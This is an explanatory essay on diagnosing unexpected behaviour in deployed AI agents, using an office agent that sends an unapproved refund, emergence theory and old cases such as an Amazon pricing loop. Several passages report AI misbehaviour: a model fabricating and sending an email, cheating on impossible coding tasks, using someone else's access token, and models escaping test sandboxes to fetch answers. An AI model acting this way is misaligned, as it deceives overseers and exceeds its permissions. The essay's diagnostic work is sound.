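# Emergent behaviour or weak guardrails: how to find the cause of unexpected behaviour in deployed AI systems

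## What counts as a design failure, a new capability or emergent behaviour

Unexpected behaviour in a deployed AI system is anything the system does that the people who build, configure or run it did not anticipate. These systems increasingly work as agents that act on files, accounts and websites as well as answer questions, so the unexpected behaviour may be deleting a folder or messaging a stranger. Observers usually either blame a fault in the design or announce that the system has a new ability. Where several agents work together, some say instead that the behaviour emerged from the group. These explanations require different evidence and different repairs, and more than one can be true of the same event.

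A hypothetical case helps distinguish design failures, new capabilities and emergent behaviour. A small firm uses an agent to handle its correspondence, and the firm's practice is for a member of staff to approve every message before it goes out. A clerk asks the agent to sort out a complaint about a late delivery. The customer then receives an email promising a refund, although no one at the firm approved the message.

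### What an agent consists of

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text but cannot send an email by itself. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes it text, picks out any request to use a tool, carries out the request and returns the result, and repeats this until the task ends. The scaffold also supplies memory, often by saving notes and adding them to the model's later input, and it may start the agent on a schedule, without a request from anyone. The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives before a user's first message. In the office it might read "You handle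 customer correspondence. Resolve complaints promptly."

Training shapes what the model does with all this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its weights, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular job. Post-training then refines this model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This reinforces any behaviour that earns a high score, even if the developers didn't intend it. If a practice task for office work gave full marks for closing a complaint and none for waiting for a supervisor, training would favour sending the email.

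### Guardrails inside the model and around it

A guardrail is anything meant to stop a system from acting outside its limits. The main kinds look like this in the office:

| Guardrail | Office example | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | After post-training, the model declines to write a threatening letter | Inside the model |
| Written rule | The system prompt contains "Send nothing without approval" | Outside the model, but it works only if the model follows it |
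| Filter | A separate program blocks messages that contain card numbers | Around the model |
| Permission | The agent can save drafts, but only staff can send them | Around the model |
| Network isolation | The agent's computer has no connection beyond the office | Around the model |
| Identity check | The mail server accepts approvals only from a manager's login | Around the model |
| Rate limit | The mail server stops the agent after ten messages an hour | Around the model |

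Training a model to refuse an act makes the act less likely, whereas a correctly set permission prevents it whatever text the model produces, unless there is a way around the permission. Refusals may also weaken when a model runs as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots.

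Written rules have a similar weakness, as a test close to the office case illustrates. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reports putting the model in computer environments where staff had made the assigned task impossible. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote and sent the email itself, using invented information. Workarounds of this general kind continued even when a system prompt discouraged them, which was not true of earlier models.

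Guardrails around the model tend to fail because someone left a gap in them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection during a test to look up answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications from a partial view of each deployment.

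### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when it is set up and prompted to get its best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes having a capability from displaying it. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing, since the prompt or the tools may have been poor.

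Propensity is how often a system does something it is able to do, in a given kind of situation. Informally, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it, capabilities are what a system can do and propensities are what it tends to do. The two need different mathematics. In the usual model for test-takers, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

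where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

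Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the system succeeds, and A scales the peak to 1. An office agent with too little initiative doesn't answer the complaint, and one with too much sends the refund.

The team used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other of each tendency. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The tendencies were fairly mild, such as preferring red over blue or answering questions beyond the model's knowledge, so it is unclear how well the method would predict whether a model sends unauthorised emails.

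Propensity can also change while capability stays the same. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 coding problems with no honest solution and counted how often the model cheated to pass. The same model cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% of the time when prompted to report unreasonable tasks instead.

### New abilities and newly noticed ones

Strictly speaking, a new capability is one that earlier systems lacked. Suppose the office agent had always been able to use the mail program's refund template, but no task had ever called for it. The first use would surprise everyone, even though the model had not changed. To find out whether the capability was new, the firm would have to test last year's model in the same situation, with the same tools, a good prompt and many attempts.

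Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning creates abilities at all, and the number of attempts a model is allowed is central to that dispute. They often measure "pass@k", the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models when each had one try, but that the base models often caught up when allowed many. They concluded that this training had not given the models any reasoning ability that the base models lacked. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls this the "amplifier" view and treats the question as open.

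Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates a new capability depends on what the base model can already do. If the model occasionally produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, training may teach it a genuinely new combination. If it lacks a component, it probably needs other training first. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some versions that performed every component reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reward. After they were given a modest number of worked examples of the combination, reinforcement learning produced large gains. An office model might likewise be able to look up an order, draft an apology and operate the mail program long before it does all three in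 sequence. Small models and artificial tasks are weak evidence about commercial agents, and Qu grants that no finite number of failed attempts can show that a solution is impossible rather than very rare.

Sometimes what looks like a new ability comes from a change in how people use the system. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas a jump in ability should have shown up as a step. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this to mean that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

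### One email, five causes

Designed-in behaviour is behaviour that someone specified in a prompt, a personality file, a platform rule or a training target. A design failure is unwanted behaviour caused by a fault in the instructions, reward, settings, environment or guardrails. The two overlap, since people can specify something and regret it. Amplified behaviour starts as a tendency in a model, a prompt or one agent, and feedback, repetition or interaction makes it stronger or more frequent. Emergent behaviour is a pattern that nobody specified and that arises from the interaction of parts. Bengio and colleagues use "emergent capabilities" differently, to mean abilities that arise unexpectedly in training, which a single model can have without any other agent involved.

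Suppose first that the cause was an ambiguous instruction. The clerk typed "sort this out", which can easily mean "reply to her". If the clerk had typed "draft a reply for me to check", the agent would have produced a draft. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which someone asks an agent to "reduce customer churn" and it starts contacting the facilities team about office layouts. If the system prompt told the agent to settle small complaints without waiting, the agent sent the email by design.

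The system lacked a permission check. Staff believed that the mail account held messages for approval, but it did not. Almost any competent model in the agent's place could have sent the email. Once the firm adds the check, the agent may keep trying to send emails, and the log will show the attempts, but none will reach the customer.

If training had rewarded the habit, the same model would also send without approval at other firms and under differently worded prompts, and it might close support tickets too early. Rewording the request would help only somewhat. Comparing the model before and after the relevant stage of training would show that the rate of unapproved sending had risen. That would make the behaviour amplified, and also a design failure if the developers had scored the wrong thing.

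A new skill is the more likely explanation if the permission check was in place and working, and the agent got past it in a way that older models never find, even with the same opportunity and many attempts. TechTarget reports a roughly similar incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to retrieve the answers to a test. Kimi K3, by contrast, had needed only an open connection. The break-in shows what those two models could do, but not whether earlier models could have done the same.

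Agents that share notes can copy each other's behaviour. Say the firm runs five agents with shared notes. One of them, with proper approval, sends a refund and records "refund sent, complaint closed". The others read that note with their next tasks and begin sending refunds without approval. None of them sends unapproved refunds when run alone with empty notes. The behaviour is amplified if one agent's habit has spread, and emergent if the group has settled into a routine that no agent had and nobody wrote. Agents built on the same model can also fail in the same way without any contact, which can look like copying. Bengio and colleagues warn of both spreading errors and shared failures, and noted in early 2026 that evidence of either in deployed systems was limited.

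The comparisons in these five versions are counterfactual tests, in which someone reruns the situation with one suspected cause changed and checks whether the behaviour changes. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence. In resampling, investigators restart the model many times from one point in a recorded run, often after editing the record, and count how often each behaviour follows. All these tests are complicated by evaluation awareness, which is when a model concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. It may then behave differently in the rerun than it did in the office.

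### Why one event can have several causes

Guardrails determine which acts are possible, capabilities let the system carry them out, and propensities determine whether it does. The refund email needed an open route to the customer, the ability to write and send a message, and a tendency to send rather than ask. Bengio and colleagues use the same division for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI systems, looking for sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, also lists capabilities and propensities as sources of risk, alongside "affordances" such as access to tools and the level of human oversight.

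Asking whether an incident came from a design failure or a new capability is often a mistake, because it can take both. In one incident from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to submit a code change to GitHub, but the model had no login. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it had evidence belonged to someone else, and used it. The incident would not have happened if nobody had left the token accessible, if the model had been unable to find and use it, or if the model had asked first. A new ability can also turn a previously harmless gap into a design failure, as when a check that stopped last year's model does not stop this year's. The next section describes such joint causes more formally.

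The right repair depends on the cause. Rewording the clerk's request doesn't restrict an open mail account, and a rewarded habit can still appear in the calendar or the accounts after the firm adds a check on outgoing mail. If the skill is new, the firm has to review every guardrail it chose for a weaker model. If the agents copied one another, retraining each one separately may not address the shared notes.

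The classification also matters for responsibility. The clerk wrote the request, the firm set the permissions, a software supplier may have built the scaffold, and the developer chose the rewards. Calling the email "emergent" can make it look as though none of them is answerable, even though someone decided to give five agents the same notes. Bengio and colleagues regard liability for harm by agents as an unsettled problem that is particularly hard when several agents interact, because it may be difficult to establish when and how the failure occurred.

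## The rival explanations and what each predicts

AI borrowed the idea of emergence from physics, philosophy and the study of simulated life, where it means something more modest than popular use suggests. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. His most striking example was superconductivity, in which a current flows without resistance. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone succeeded. An engineer who has an agent's weights, prompt and scaffold may likewise be unable to predict what five copies of it will do together.

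The philosopher Bedau (1997) turned this intuition into a definition in *Weak Emergence*. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off small patterns that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

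Every cell in such a system follows the rule throughout. Bedau contrasts this weak emergence with "strong" emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. He finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". The rules and starting conditions completely explain a weakly emergent pattern, so changing the rules can change the pattern. The people who wrote the rules can therefore still be at fault for weakly emergent behaviour.

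The definition is less helpful for language models because it is too broad. In practice, nobody can work out what a large model will write without running it, so even one unapproved email from one agent would probably count as emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, also requires the pattern to be compressible, which means roughly that it can be described more briefly than by listing what every part is doing. This excludes disordered behaviour but still admits a recurring fault caused by a badly worded prompt, since that can also be described briefly.

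### Whether surprise is enough

Bedau's definition depends only on whether a derivation without simulation exists, not on what any observer knows or expects. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), instead made surprise part of the test. On their account, behaviour is emergent when a designer specifies local interactions, an observer who knows the design describes the overall behaviour in different terms, and the link between the interactions and the behaviour is unobvious enough to surprise the observer.

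Under this test, the same behaviour could stop counting as emergent once it becomes familiar. Simulated birds will form a flock if they keep their distance from one another, match their neighbours' heading and steer towards their neighbours' average position. This flocking counted as emergent when it was new in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues thought it might no longer pass, because the technique had become routine in computer graphics. A robot that seeks walls and avoids obstacles ends up following walls, and it fails the test because anyone who knows its two rules can predict this.

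Even on this test, surprise is not enough, because the observer must also know the system's design. People who see strange behaviour in a deployed agent often don't know its system prompt, its stored notes or what its user typed five minutes earlier, and that may be the only reason they are surprised. Ronald and colleagues also noticed a double standard. A programmer debugs a bank's accounting program when it does something odd, but researchers who see something odd in a society of simulated agents may record it as "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause. Surprise is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

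### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the word in a different sense, which concerns single models. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then jumped well above chance. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. If abilities really appear like this, a developer could release a slightly larger model and find that it does something dangerous which its predecessor had shown no sign of in any test.

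The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and that an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p).

The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps that must all succeed. For a task of ten steps it gives:

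| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model in this invented series makes one fewer mistake than the one before. If only complete successes count, scores stay almost at zero for three models and then jump. Small tests make the jump look more sudden, because on 100 problems the weakest model would score zero about nine times in ten, and the next one about half the time.

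Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they added more test problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics that give no credit for close answers. In image models, they produced "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh metric. They grant that the independence assumption is false, but the curves still roughly matched the predictions.

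Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objected that a smooth metric can be the wrong one, since a model can assign a steadily rising probability to the correct option without getting any better at telling it from the incorrect ones. The paper's alternative, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports it, is to call an ability emergent if models with a high pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also maintains that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps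 after the metric is changed.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has advanced the debate by training the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any seen in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, and the clusters remained under a continuous metric. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. There was also a real threshold size below which no run succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

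They saw the same split in a more realistic case. They reset the last layer of a small Qwen model from Alibaba 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge.

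*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. On balance, scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, and chance in training explains some of the rest.

The scoring problem is especially likely to affect incidents with deployed agents, because the event that makes the news is usually all-or-nothing. Escaping a test environment takes a chain of steps, and a model that completes eight out of ten usually goes unreported. An investigator who tests earlier models for comparison therefore needs to record how many steps each one completed.

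### What it means to call something a cause

A factor is a counterfactual cause of an outcome if changing that factor alone would have prevented the outcome or made it less frequent. In practice, it is hard to change one factor while keeping everything else the same.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, came close to doing so inside a model. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random starting points for each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different moments in different runs, though on average they appeared earlier in larger models. The team suspected that copies without an ability lacked the right attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on at each point.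 They took the last saved copy without the ability and replaced the patterns in up to 16 of its attention heads with those from the next copy, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The older copy's chance of producing the right answer rose most of the way to the newer one's.

That is much better evidence than a graph in which attention and ability change together. But it comes from very simple tasks and models of at most 410 million parameters, and the team chose the heads by how much each one helped. Nobody can examine the parts of a commercial agent and its surroundings this precisely, but a firm can often rerun the agent with a different model or guardrail and count how often the behaviour occurs.

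### When the guardrail and the model both change

Suppose a firm does this for its office agent, with an old and a new model, each with the approval check on and off. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which the agent does something harmful.

| | Guardrail on | Guardrail off |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 3% | 40% |

Going from the old model with the guardrail to the new model without it raises the rate by 39 percentage points. Removing the guardrail from the old model adds only 1 point, and giving the new model to a firm whose guardrail works adds only 2. The remaining 36 points appear only when both changes happen together. Statisticians call this the interaction:

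40 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 36.

Neither the new model nor the missing guardrail fully explains the harm by itself. The old model did almost no harm without the guardrail, and the new model did little harm with it on. Each explanation is true if the other change is taken for granted, so a firm that had already installed the new model would naturally blame the missing guardrail, while one that had never had a guardrail would blame the upgrade.

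People who want a single number for each cause sometimes use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each factor adds over every order in which the changes could have happened. Changing the guardrail adds 1 point if it happens first and 37 if it happens second. Changing the model adds 2 points if it happens first and 38 if it happens second.

Guardrail: (1 + 37) / 2 = 19

Model: (2 + 38) / 2 = 20

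The shares add up to 39, as they should. The method gives each side half of the interaction, or 18 points, which is a reasonable convention for sharing out blame but a bad guide to repairs. Restoring the guardrail would bring the rate down from 40% to 3%, not to the 21% that someone who reads "19 points" might expect.

Whether two causes appear to interact can depend on whether their risks are assumed to add or multiply, just as an ability can appear sudden because of the metric used. If the risks multiplied, removing the guardrail would double the rate and the new model would triple it, so both together would give 6%. The invented figure of 40% shows an interaction under either assumption, but a figure of 6% would have shown one only if the risks were assumed to add.

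The number of runs also matters. With 100 runs for each combination, chance would not plausibly explain a difference between 3% and 40%, but a difference between 1% and 2% would be one event against two. Even 1,000 runs for each would leave some doubt about whether the smaller difference was real.

### Measuring what a group adds

Interaction between agents calls for another comparison. The amplification ratio is the rate of a behaviour among interacting agents divided by the rate among the same agents run alone:

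A = rate together / rate alone.

If an agent sends unapproved refunds in 3% of its tasks when it works alone and in 12% when it shares notes with four others, the ratio A is 12/3, or 4. A ratio of 1 means contact makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means contact reduces the behaviour.

The ratio is easy to get wrong. Both rates have to refer to the same unit, for instance refunds per agent per task. Five agents that never communicate, each with a 3% chance of misbehaving, have a 14% chance that at least one of them does. An investigator who compares that 14% with one agent's 3% will find amplification where there is none. If the agents never misbehave alone, the ratio has no value, because the denominator is zero. Zero cases in 300 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so the most anyone could say about a group rate of 12% is that A is probably at least 12. A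 behaviour that looks wholly new in the group may then be a rare one made common. (The models may also have read about similar group experiments in training, an objection that belongs with the experiments themselves.)

A high ratio does not show how the group produces the behaviour, either. The agents may all be copying one member of the group, or they may have taken on different roles that complement each other. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test for complementary roles, based on information theory.

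The basic quantity is mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. When there are two sources, researchers can divide the information they carry about Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both together. If two fair coins are tossed, seeing one doesn't help you guess whether they match, but seeing both gives you the answer, so all of the information about whether they match is synergistic.

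In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to hit a hidden target. They could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To succeed, the agents must respond differently from one another, because if they all react to "too high" by lowering their guesses by the same amount, the total overshoots and the group swings back and forth.

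One of the tests looks at the group's error V, the difference between the sum and the target. Writing Xₖ for how far agent k's guess lies from an equal share of the target, Riedl computes

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

S is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the individual guesses do when added together. Another test measures synergy in pairs of agents, and another checks whether three agents together predict the group's error. To rule out chance, Riedl repeated the calculations on shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess. Others shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own behaviour but broke its alignment with the others.

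Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, an invented persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Synergy was above its baseline in all three. The agents' joint behaviour reliably predicted the group's error only when they were told to think about the others, and those groups also had the clearest division into stable roles. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Three other capable models gave similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to stop swinging.

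These results support a general claim about groups of this kind, but not a conclusion about any particular group. On the test of the group's error, only about 3.5% of the groups individually showed a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, and an investigator with one incident and one group of agents usually has nothing to pool. Riedl also notes that the work uses a single task and that some of the measures can detect synergy only between pairs.

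Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, go further and propose that a system's behaviour should be called emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They present this as an improvement on the 2022 definition because it does not depend on how performance is scored. Applying it still requires choosing a way to calculate redundancy. Researchers have proposed several, some resting on incompatible requirements, and Riedl and Rosas accept that none is best for every purpose. The full calculation is also impractical for six or more sources.

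Their criterion is narrower than the everyday idea of a pattern that nobody specified. If five office agents read one another's notes and all begin to send refunds, their behaviour becomes more alike, which mostly adds redundancy. The test might well score such a group low even though contact between the agents caused the trouble. The amplification ratio is the better tool for copying.

### When different causes leave the same record

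Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same record. Suppose the firm in the two-by-two example had upgraded its model and accidentally switched off its approval check on the same day. Its logs would show harm in 1% of runs before that day and 40% after. If only the guardrail mattered, the old model without the check would also have caused harm in 40% of runs. If only the model mattered, the new model would have done so even with the check. In the invented example, the figures for these two combinations are 2% and 3%, so most of the harm required both changes. All three possibilities fit the logs, because the firm never ran either of the combinations that would distinguish them. More logs of the same kind would not help, however detailed they were.

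Scaling curves have the same problem when there is only one training run at each size. A jump fits equally well with the view that models gain an ability once they reach a certain size and with Zhao and colleagues' view that the odds of learning it rise gradually with size.

To tell the explanations apart, investigators have to change something. The table shows what each explanation predicts for four changes. Swapping the model means replacing it with an older one or one with different training.

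| Explanation | Clarify the prompt | Restore the guardrail | Swap the model | Isolate the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or ambiguous instruction | Behaviour largely stops | Harm stops, attempts continue | Other models do much the same | Little change |
| Missing guardrail | Fewer attempts, but some still succeed | Harm stops, attempts continue | Any competent model can do it | Little change |
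| Tendency from training | Falls somewhat, returns under other wording | Harm stops here, similar acts appear elsewhere | Rate changes a lot | Behaviour persists |
| New capability | Model may hold back, but succeeds when asked | A check that held older models may fail | Older models fail even with good prompts and many tries | Behaviour persists |
| Amplified by the group | Falls if the prompt started it | Harm stops, agents still copy attempts | Starting rate changes, and perhaps the ratio | Falls to the rate for agents alone |
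| Emergent from the group | Pattern may change in ways that are hard to foresee | Single acts stop, the routine may take another route | Pattern may change or vanish | Pattern disappears |

Restoring the guardrail is usually the most urgent of these steps but the least informative about the cause, because a working check stops the harm under nearly every explanation. It becomes a useful test if the firm also counts blocked attempts. The results of swapping the model are hard to interpret because the swap changes capability, propensity and the interpretation of the prompt all at once.

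The group may also have contributed to a problem that a new prompt cures, since Riedl's agents coordinated differently after their instructions changed. Isolating an agent removes both the other agents' messages and its ongoing interaction with them. One way to separate the two effects is to give a lone agent a fixed copy of the notes from the incident. If it misbehaves, the content of the notes is enough to cause the problem without a continuing exchange between agents.

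Investigators can recognise joint causes by reversing one change at a time. In the two-by-two example, restoring the guardrail removes 37 of the 40 points and going back to the old model removes 38. Independent causes whose effects simply added up could not each account for nearly all of the harm. Causes that can each produce the harm alone are easier to miss. If a system prompt tells the agents to send refunds and their shared notes encourage the same thing, correcting either one alone may achieve nothing, and investigators could wrongly rule out both unless they also test correcting them together.

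## Earlier automated systems whose collective behaviour was traced to design

Tests like these matter less for many older automated systems, which followed rules simple enough to state in a sentence. People could work out what those rules should produce in combination and compare that with records of what happened. The systems in the later cases learned their behaviour, which was harder to trace.

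### The $23 million book

In spring 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recalls that he first thought the price was a graduate student's joke. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* reports that by the next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

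Eisen kept watching and found a pattern, which Braverman (2011), in *Amazon's $24m book*, quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

which is growth of about 27% a day. When profnath was asking $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule implies a price of about $2.20 million. Ten more rounds multiply that by 10.78 and give $23.7 million. The actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) records.

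Eisen inferred the pricing rule from only the public prices, without seeing either program, but a later price change supports his explanation. Someone at profnath apparently noticed the problem and cut the price to $106.23. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that bordeebook's price then moved to $134.97, which matches the inferred rule. The sellers' motives are less certain. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else, while bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in.

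The missing guardrail was a price cap. The table shows what bordeebook would have charged if the loop had started at $100, with and without a $1,000 cap on its price.

| Rounds | No cap | $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $11,600 | $1,000 |
| 30 | $125,000 | $1,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million | $1,000 |
| 52 | $23.4 million | $1,000 |

With the cap in place, profnath's price would have settled at $998.30. A cap on profnath alone would also have stopped the increases, with bordeebook's price settling at $1,270.59. Either way, the book would still have cost about ten times too much, because a cap limits the price but doesn't correct the bad pricing rule.

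The rising price was emergent in the sense used here, since neither seller specified it and neither program would have produced it against a rival with a fixed price. The amplification ratio is therefore undefined. The price rise doesn't meet Bedau's stricter definition, because the price after any number of rounds can be calculated by multiplication, without a simulation. It was also a design failure that either seller could have prevented.

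### Wikipedia's bot fights

Researchers disagreed about whether Wikipedia's bots had behaved strangely at all. Volunteers run these programs to repair links, undo vandalism and do other routine editing. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied 1,549 bots in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

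On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots about 105 times in that period, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The team described these exchanges as "sterile 'fights'", and the press wrote about bot wars. The team thought the exchanges probably arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

The comparison of 105 with 3 is a poor measure of conflict between bots, because bots make far more edits than people do. Reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of bots' edits on English Wikipedia, compared with an equivalent figure of 7.9% for humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that the higher count did not mean that bots fought more than humans.

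A more basic problem is that a revert is not always a disagreement. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, rebuilt the data for seven languages up to the end of 2016, using a list of 6,522 bot accounts. They found 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, 561,936 of them in articles. Half of the article reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. In 93.9% of the article reverts, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on the same article.

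That figure seems to contradict the earlier study, which found that 46% of bot pairs on English Wikipedia had reciprocated at least once. The results differ mainly because the two studies used different units. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair's whole history across the encyclopedia, in which two busy bots could undo each other's work on unrelated pages. Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair one article at a time, since a fight would have to take place on a single article.

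They then examined individual cases. One supposed fight, which the first research team had mentioned to journalists, concerned a page that redirected readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Human editors renamed the article to change the spacing around a dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect. Later that year another person changed the title back, so DarknessBot updated the redirect again, which restored the old version. Both bots were running the same code for the same purpose. A larger example came in March 2013, when Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks. Its operator had permission to remove links that a new central database had made redundant.

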